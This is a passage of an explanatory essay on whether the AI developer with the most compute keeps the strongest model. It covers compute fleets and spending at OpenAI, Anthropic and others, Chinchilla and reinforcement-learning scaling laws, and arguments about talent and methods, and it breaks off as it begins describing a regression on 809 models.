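# Does the biggest spender keep the best AI model, and can customers tell?

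## What it means to lead in scale

AI developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power, or compute, to build them. One might expect the developer with the most compute to have the strongest model, but in autumn 2026 it did not look that way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had almost certainly been well behind OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in compute at the end of 2025; in November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) nonetheless ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, and much of what outsiders know about AI compute comes from its estimates.)

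Scale leadership means having more computing power for building AI models than any rival. The frontier means the strongest models at a given time and the developers that make them. Whether scale leadership puts a developer at the frontier depends a lot on what counts as spending and what counts as strong, and it is easy to switch definitions partway through an argument.

### How compute goes into a model

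A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. Training means adjusting those numbers until the output is useful. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. (xAI has since become part of SpaceX and now goes by SpaceXAI.)

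The work runs on specialized chips, usually measured against Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) each can do per second on paper by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. A developer's compute fleet is the total, in H100-equivalents, of all the AI chips it uses for research, training and serving customers. Fleet size measures capacity, whereas training compute is the amount of computation done to train one model.

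Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3, took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost about $490 million. The estimate is very uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague. That much training would take 200,000 H100s about 51 days, or a million H100s about ten days if a single run could keep them all busy.

Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation more probable. Post-training then turns this predictor into something people can use. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as a math problem or code that must pass a test, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

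Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement learning methods then reduced the pretraining needed to reach a given level of performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is approximate and varies with the test, but it helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still did better on many useful tasks.

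Compute also matters after training. Running a finished model is called inference, and a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it replies uses more inference compute and often gives a better answer. For instance, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes five reasoning levels for Claude Opus 5, from low to max. The same weights can therefore get different scores on the same test, at different prices.

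Those tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An index such as the one from Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one number. Most of the models discussed here are closed, meaning that customers can reach them only through the developer or one of its cloud partners. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer doesn't have to own or rent enough chips to serve every user.

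### Who is the largest spender?

The most obvious measure of scale is annual spending. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing bill at $16.3 billion and Anthropic's at $6.8 billion, or 42 percent as much. The gap was smaller in the electrical capacity of the data centers each company was using at the end of that year. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for itself and, in a memo to investors, put Anthropic at 1.4, about three quarters as much. Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so its annual bill would not reflect a full year of use. It also relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which may cost less to rent, and Amazon's do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. The accounting may also differ. And the 1.4 gigawatts is OpenAI's estimate of a competitor, so it deserves some suspicion.

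A ranking of fleets from December 2025 is also a somewhat stale guide to what each company could afford when the models of November 2026 were in training. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, which had committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

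If leading in scale means only spending the most money, the leader may not be an AI laboratory. Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*. That sum pays for much besides building models, and other companies use many of the chips Amazon buys.

Fleet size has the same problem, because the number of chips a company owns can differ from the number it uses for frontier models. Google owns more AI compute than any other firm, around a quarter of the world's total by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. It is therefore unclear whether Google had a larger fleet working on frontier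 models than OpenAI, which owns almost no chips.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest known AI data center, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Cursor and Reflection, as users alongside SpaceXAI. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of this site and all of its older neighbor, Colossus 1. Crediting all the chips to their owner therefore counts a rival's compute as SpaceXAI's.

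The remaining measure is the largest single training run, and the leader changes again. Epoch AI gives the record among known runs to Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, although xAI probably had the smallest fleet of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. Larger runs may have gone undisclosed, because developers of closed models now publish very little about their training. Some of the estimates that fill this gap also can't be used to show that more compute produces higher benchmark scores. For example, Epoch AI based its figure for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, partly on the model's benchmark scores.

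A company with a modest fleet of chips can hold the record for the largest run, mainly because one run does not need the whole fleet. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. The size of a company's biggest run therefore depends largely on how it chooses to use its chips. OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5 while its total budget for research compute was rising.

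### Where a laboratory's compute goes

A developer divides its compute between serving customers (inference) and research and development (R&D), which includes training. The split varies by company and year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. By 2025 the split was roughly even, which puts R&D at about $8 billion of OpenAI's $16.3 billion compute bill. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Its research compute was therefore about half of OpenAI's, a slightly smaller gap than the one between their total bills. Anthropic then shifted further toward research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

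A developer with a billion users needs a huge number of chips to answer their questions. Chips used for this are not training the next model, though the revenue they bring in can pay for more chips.

Most of the R&D share does not go into the models that customers see, either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared total R&D compute spending with the cost of final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. They had data for OpenAI and for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its FLOP by the work one chip does in an hour, at the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, and multiplying the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs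 accounted for 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

The rest paid for running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, trying out ideas and training models that were never released. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers do this because they want to be sure the method is right before committing to a long, expensive pretraining run.

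These percentages are uncertain. The cost estimate for GPT-4.5, the most expensive OpenAI model of the period, is based on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Combining the low values with the low rental price gives about $130 million, and combining the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Still, only a very large error could turn a tenth into a majority, and the pattern holds for companies whose budgets differ by a factor of more than twenty.

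The size of the final run is therefore a poor measure of what a developer spends on getting better. A large fleet can allow a bigger run, and it can also let researchers test more ideas before they commit to one. Those tests largely produce knowledge, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who picks up that knowledge from outside might reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

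### What counts as the strongest model?

Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it can access and test. The best released model is the one that matters to most customers, and outsiders can carefully compare only released models.

The best model on public release need not be the best in existence. Developers finish models well before they sell them, and some they never release. The main training run for GPT-4.5 probably ended in September 2024, but the public didn't get the model until February 2025. If the developer with the most compute is also slower or more cautious about releasing its models, it could have the strongest model while ranking second in every public table. A company that leads the table could also have little in reserve. Release dates also add noise to the rankings, since a developer that launched last week has an advantage over one that will launch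 next month.

The best model for a given job may be a different one again. In a September 2026 test of reasoning over professional documents, models worked from 100 PDF files containing 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes, and passed a task only if their answer met every criterion written by experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2 percent. A law firm with many contracts to review would have had good reason to prefer the OpenAI model, regardless of the models' ranks on the overall index. Price can also outweigh rank. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was cheaper to run than its Claude Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

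The puzzle of autumn 2026 thus comes from comparing a fleet estimate for the end of 2025 with a ranking of released models from eleven months later. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that Anthropic won with less compute on every measure, or that OpenAI had no stronger unreleased model.

People disagree about whether having the most compute keeps a developer ahead. Some think the developer with the most compute will tend to keep the strongest model, because capability keeps rising with compute. Others think the lead shrinks over time, because methods spread and the cost of matching any given level of capability keeps falling. A third view is that the lead persists but is no longer visible, because the top models now score close to the maximum on the tests people use to compare them.

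## How capability depends on compute and data

All three views start from the finding that a model's error falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve as developers put more compute and data into training. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Developers use scaling laws to forecast how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it, and to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text.

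### The pretraining formulas

A language model's prediction error is called loss. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 50 percent means a loss of 0.69, and 10 percent means 2.3. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, and a lower average means better predictions.

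Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss changes with scale by training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of the number of parameters (exponent 0.076), the number of tokens (0.095) and the amount of compute (0.050), as long as nothing else was in short supply. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95, and doubling the compute multiplies it by about 0.97.

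They also gave the usual rule for estimating training compute. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. So C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues favored larger models. Given ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Much of the field did the same. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

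Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too big for their budgets. Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. A loss read off partway through a long schedule is worse than the loss of a short run with a schedule of its own, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of the run and trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and text should grow in about equal proportion, and fitted this formula:

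L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of the finished model, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because many continuations of a sentence are reasonable and the text so far doesn't determine which one comes next. The reducible error is the sum of two penalties, A/N^α for having a finite model and B/D^β for training it on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

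The power laws of 2020 did not include E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out of such fits makes the exponents far too small.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly everything they measured and was cheaper to run. People have called the formula the Chinchilla law ever since.

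The Chinchilla paper published the wrong constants for its scaling curve. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of the dots in one of the original charts and fitted the curve again. The published constants fit these points poorly. They also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with the original paper's other two methods. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them, and the paper then rounded the exponents. The corrected fit gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with Chinchilla's training.

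### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer splits its budget optimally, both penalties shrink at the same rate as compute grows, so the reducible error is proportional to C^-(αβ/(α+β)). Putting the fitted exponents into that expression gives the lower half of this table.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues (unrounded) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
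| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent on compute | −0.155 | −0.178 |
| Reducible error removed by 2× compute | 10% | 12% |
| Reducible error removed by 10× compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible error | 88× | 49× |

Chinchilla, for example, used about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9×10^23, FLOP of training compute. The corrected formula gives a penalty of 0.081 for the size of the model and 0.075 for the amount of text, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Ten times the compute, divided well between model size and text, would cut the combined penalty from 0.157 to 0.104 and the loss to 1.92. That would remove a third of the reducible error but lower the total loss by less than 3 percent. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the right token would rise from 13.9 percent to 14.6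 percent, and no amount of compute would take it past 16.2 percent.

In 2025, OpenAI had about twice as much research compute as Anthropic. If each company had used all its research compute for a single training run, with identical methods, the formula would give OpenAI about 12 percent less reducible error, a reduction of under 1 percent in total loss.

Identical methods are a big assumption, however. The formula describes one set of training methods at a time, and better methods shift the whole curve. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months, then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models. By that comparison, Meta could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Researchers express such gains as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied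 by the gain from better methods. Maverick was well behind the best models of its day, so part of Meta's gain was probably catching up. Still, a tenfold gain from better methods adds much more effective compute than a twofold lead in chips.

Gopher and Chinchilla show how much a training recipe can matter. The corrected formula gives Gopher a reducible error of 0.182 and Chinchilla one of 0.157. DeepMind got that improvement by dividing nearly the same compute differently between model size and training data. Doubling the compute would have reduced the error by roughly as much.

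Researchers still use the Chinchilla formula, but newer work treats it as one of several tools. The formula assumes that each training run uses well-tuned settings, such as a suitable learning rate, and it can't predict the final loss of a badly tuned run. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that predicts loss from the full list of training settings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also recommends fitting a neural network instead of a fixed equation.

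*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of scaling methods, found that the old formula extrapolates loss more accurately than Kaplan and colleagues' power law, but does not predict the best size for a larger model any better. Whether a method got the size right depended mostly on which small runs the researchers had trained first. A developer that can afford many well-chosen small runs should therefore plan its large run better.

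### Running short of text

At 20 tokens per parameter, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a one-trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens, and a ten-trillion-parameter model about 216 trillion. Grok 4's training run is estimated at 5×10^26 FLOP. If all of that compute went into pretraining, it would need about 41 trillion tokens.

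How soon developers run out of text depends on how much usable text they have, which they don't publish. Suppose the supply is 200 trillion distinct tokens. Training by the 20-to-1 rule would then use all of it at about 1.2×10^28 FLOP, or 24 times Grok 4's compute. The limit could come much sooner for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. If a sparse model does best with 240 tokens per active parameter, a run of 2×10^28 FLOP would need about 900 trillion tokens, four and a half times the assumed supply. These figures are very sensitive to their assumptions, but a shortfall within a few generations of models is plausible.

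Running out of fresh text would make further progress more expensive but would not stop it, because the data penalty B/D^β would stop shrinking while the parameter penalty A/N^α continued to shrink. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives a harsher version of the law in which only the larger penalty counts, so extra parameters bring no benefit once text is the bottleneck. In this version, the Chinchilla formula is a special case that holds when the two penalties are in balance.

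A developer can also train on the same text more than once. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run made about six passes over their full dataset, and they saw no harm from the repetition except possibly in the very largest models. With much smaller datasets, more training eventually made predictions on new text worse, and they had to stop early. The amount of distinct text is then the limit, and doubling it lowers the loss by about 6 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs all used less than one full pass, so their formula doesn't establish how much a second or third pass helps.

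Synthetic data, meaning text produced by a model, is another way to turn compute into training material. It seems to work best when the output can be checked. For example, a program can run generated code or compare an answer with a known one, and discard the failures. The results also depend on which model is trained on the data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two mid-sized open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on 40,000 math solutions that a larger Qwen model had written, keeping only the suitable ones. Outside math, the trained Qwen model got worse at many subjects but improved at some, while the Gemma model got worse at everything they tested. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained Qwen model being a closer match for the model that wrote the solutions.

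Reinforcement learning loosens the limit in a different way. The model writes its own attempts, so the same problem can yield new training material on every pass. The benefit also runs out, because a model has little left to learn from a problem it solves nearly every time.

### From error to test scores

Customers care about correct answers, but test scores track loss much less regularly than loss tracks compute. A score can't go below zero or above 100 percent, so a straight line can fit it only over a limited range. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve instead. Weak models score near the level of guessing, then scores climb steeply as models improve and flatten out near the top. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) use such a curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and cite Ruan and colleagues (2024), who fitted accuracy similarly.

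The log-odds of a test score are ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of correct answers. If log-odds rise steadily as a model improves, the score follows an S-shaped curve. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a score from 5 to 13 percent or from 50 to 73 percent, but only from 95 to 98 percent, so a lead becomes hard to see on an easy test.

Each test has its own S-curve, with a midpoint, steepness and ceiling that nobody can predict from the loss. Chinchilla and Gopher illustrate this well because they had the same compute and similar training data. Chinchilla's loss on a set of Wikipedia articles was about 4 percent lower. (Hoffmann and colleagues warn that even this may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, since its larger training set could have included some of the test text.) On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did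 better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics. On a reading test for middle-school students, it scored almost 12 points higher. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, both models scored 81.8 percent.

Forecasters did not expect the MMLU result either. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

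In Majumdar's theory, the ceilings differ because questions vary in how much of the right answer they determine, which more compute can't change. A request for a proof settles what counts as correct, but a request for a good short story leaves a lot to the reader's taste, so no model can satisfy every reader every time. When the missing information exists but the model doesn't have it, a search tool or a longer prompt can raise the ceiling. In Majumdar's survey of benchmark scores, the best scores were mostly near perfect on math tests where the top models had bunched together, while scores on writing tests tended to level off well short of that. This fits the theory, although flawed scoring of the writing tests could produce the same pattern.

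In controlled experiments, a language model's loss can closely track its performance on tasks. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games and tested them on chess puzzles. For a given amount of compute, the mix of model size and data that gave the lowest loss also gave close to the best puzzle scores. Commercial models have far more varied training and uses, so there is less reason to expect their loss to track performance as closely.

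### Training by trial and error

The formulas so far describe pretraining, but much of the progress since late 2024 has come from other methods. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest investment in pretraining at the time, scores 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, came out two months earlier and scores 142. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

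Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning follows a curve as dependable as the pretraining ones. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on it, mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on math problems. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems held back from training. The curve they fitted is:

R(C) = R₀ + (Rmax − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^k)

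R(C) is the pass rate after spending compute C on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. Rmax is the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how steep the climb is. (Khatri and colleagues write A for the ceiling and B for the steepness, which have nothing to do with A and B in the Chinchilla law.)

In one set of comparisons, the best recipe had a k of about 2. With that value, a model has made 20 percent of its total gain at half of Cmid, 50 percent at Cmid, 80 percent at twice Cmid and 94 percent at four times Cmid. Doubling compute can therefore bring almost a third of the total gain or only a few percent of it, depending on where the developer is on the curve. In pretraining, by contrast, every doubling removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss under the Chinchilla law.

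Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the actual results stayed close to it. They also found that recipes have different ceilings. Their own leveled off at a pass rate of about 0.61, higher than any of the published recipes they compared it with. At one stage, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain that extra compute could not have produced with the old arithmetic.

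Some training recipes that looked better in short runs also fell behind in long ones. This favors developers with enough spare compute to run the longer tests.

It is harder to say whether the curve really flattens, because most runs stop too early to show it. Meta reports that Muse Spark's success rate rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, without flattening, but its announcement is also a product launch. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, because a short piece of an S looks straight. After that, the results of the model trained on math alone stayed closer to the line, while those of the model trained on math and code curved toward a ceiling.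 Predictions were accurate for math tests but much less reliable for coding and planning. A developer can therefore forecast how more reinforcement learning will improve the skill it is training, but with less confidence for other tasks customers might ask for.

Reinforcement learning also builds on pretraining. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the loss after pretraining predicted the puzzle score after reinforcement learning. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. As the compute budget grew, the best share to give reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent for one small model. Longer pretraining was also linked to faster improvement in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Khatri and colleagues saw something similar at a larger scale, where a much bigger model passed an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth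 of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. An advantage in pretraining therefore seems to carry over, at least when the recipe afterward is the same.

### Compute spent while answering

The simplest way to use more inference compute on a question is to have the model attempt it many times. If each attempt independently has a probability p of solving the problem, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The benchmark score, usually called Pass@N, is the average of this probability over all the problems.

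Cheng and colleagues measured this on BoxNet, a planning task. Their starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, solved 3.8 percent of the problems in one attempt and 34.0 percent within 1,024 attempts. If every problem were equally hard, a 3.8 percent chance per attempt would bring the score to about 90 percent after 60 attempts and practically 100 percent after 1,024. Evidently the model had a fair chance on some problems and almost none on most of the others, and a thousandfold increase in answering compute could not make up for that.

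Reinforcement learning on math problems raised the score for a single attempt to 9.9 percent and the score for 1,024 attempts to 51.0 percent. Cheng and colleagues found that training more often raised the first score and lowered the second, especially on math tests. In those cases, the trained model had become more reliable with the approaches it used most and had largely dropped some rarer ones that occasionally worked. The developer was therefore partly paying for first-try success on problems that a customer could otherwise have solved by paying for more attempts.

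Making repeated attempts also requires a way to recognize the right answer. Developers can run code against tests, but a legal memo has no such check, and a customer would not want to read a thousand drafts to find the best one. Developers therefore rely more on longer reasoning and on several copies of a model working together. Meta's version, called Contemplating mode, has several agents reason in parallel. Meta reports that it scores 58 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and that it gives better results than one agent thinking for longer, with a similar wait.

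Customers pay for the compute used to answer each question, while the developer pays for training once. A company with many chips can offer more of that compute, but so can a smaller company whose model is cheaper to run.

### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws, which the industry treats as good news, show very poor returns. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. The charts look encouraging because their axes are logarithmic, so a steady-looking line can represent compute that multiplies at each step. Better methods reduce the compute needed, but in Ord's view they don't change how fast it grows. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3. Ord argues that anyone would hope to see a clear improvement from increases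 that large.

The arithmetic is right, and the newer formula makes it look even worse. With an irreducible error of 1.82, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97. But halving the total loss is a strange target, since most of it comes from the unpredictability of text. Under the corrected fit, halving the reducible error takes 49 times the compute, so a 70-fold jump between generations is expensive but removes slightly more than half of that error.

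Small reductions in error can also make a model much more useful. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the job correctly 36 percent of the time, assuming mistakes are independent. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds 67 percent of the time. Chinchilla's loss was only modestly lower than Gopher's, but it scored much higher on several tests. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent without being shown any examples, compared with Gopher's 29.5 percent.

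Progress since then has not slowed, though a simple reading of Ord's argument might suggest it would. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that capability kept rising quickly, but weaker evidence against Ord. Developers were also spending much more and had found new methods, so the speed-up doesn't show that each extra unit of compute raised capability by more than before.

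Ord also accepts that the spending could be rational. If somewhat better models can do much more valuable work, revenue may grow faster than benchmark scores, and may even outpace the cost of compute. That would favor a few companies that each invest as much as they can. However, on the corrected fit, a developer with half the leader's compute has only 13 percent more reducible error, and would have twice as much only with one-fiftieth of the leader's compute.

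## The case that the largest spender keeps the strongest model

Pretraining a model with twice as much compute reduces its prediction error only slightly, so the case for the largest spender has to rest on advantages beyond a single training run. More chips let a developer test more ideas, which gives good researchers a reason to work there. More chips also let the developer serve more customers, whose payments fund further chip purchases.

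### What OpenAI told its investors

OpenAI made a commercial version of this argument in April 2026, in a memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." The newsletter writer taekim quoted the main passages in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI wrote that "scale is now a real differentiator" and that its capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. It planned to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030. It expected Anthropic to have 3 or 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 or 8 by the end of 2027, and said its lead was widening.

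Most of the quoted argument is about customers. OpenAI called compute "a product constraint", meaning that a company short of chips can't serve everyone who wants its models. It said its own capacity let it offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people and be more generous to outside software developers. taekim agreed, and added that Claude often went down under heavy demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been much more critical of this kind of spending, saying in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing" and taking too much risk.

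OpenAI had an interest in persuading its investors that its huge bills were an advantage. Its forecast of a widening lead also looks doubtful in hindsight, since by autumn Anthropic's compute spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic was short of chips because so many people wanted Claude. The company's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. A chip shortage handicaps a company growing that fast, but it doesn't by itself make the company's model weaker. It could do so if serving customers used up the chips that researchers needed.

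### New ideas and the people who have them

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho mostly rejects the idea that a developer with far fewer chips than its rivals can make up for it with better methods. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A new method that makes everyone's training three times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Better methods can close the gap only if they help the poorer developer much more than the richer one.

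Companies with smaller budgets might be more inventive because they have to look for savings. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came up with several well-known ones, including GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A company about to start an enormous training run may stick to a proven recipe because failure would cost so much.

Ho thinks the advantages of having more compute are at least as large. Researchers often need a lot of compute to test whether a method still works at scale, which is one reason experiments take most of a laboratory's research compute. Some of the best methods also save more compute as training runs grow. Ho's example is the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Suppose a method makes training three times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP and five times as efficient at 10^26. A developer training with 10^26 FLOP would then have almost 17 times the effective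 compute of a rival training with 10^25, even if both used the same method.

Ho also notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both companies also had many of the field's best researchers, and Ho concedes that the original ideas may not have needed much compute. Followers benefit from copying, but leaders can copy too. Ho expects training on a stronger model's outputs to help followers more, though probably not enough to cover a tenfold gap.

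One argument is that the largest spender can attract talent, partly by paying more. According to Ho, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for purchasing power, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The richest companies also hire researchers away from their rivals, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

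That helps explain why DeepSeek has trouble competing with OpenAI for staff. It explains little about the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay their junior researchers about the same even though OpenAI had about twice as much research compute as Anthropic in 2025.

Google is an awkward case for the talent argument, since it owns more AI compute than any other company. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) describes burnout at Google DeepMind in July 2026. Some of the people Axios spoke to blamed a contract with the Pentagon, and one former research scientist, Alex Turner, had resigned over Google's military work. Others blamed the feeling of being a step behind competitors. An employee who had worked on model training said that Google was busy defending its search business from ChatGPT and did not make agentic coding a priority. (Agentic coding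 means having a model write and test software over many steps with little help.)

These accounts come from a few insiders, and Google recovered quickly enough to release four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Still, having a large fleet evidently did not keep Google's researchers happy or lead its managers to choose the right product.

### A regression on 809 models

The main statistical evidence comes from three researchers at MIT. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how far differences between models come from compute and how far from know-how. They gathered 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions. They adjusted the scores for lucky guesses, estimated training compute with the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, and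 fitted this equation:

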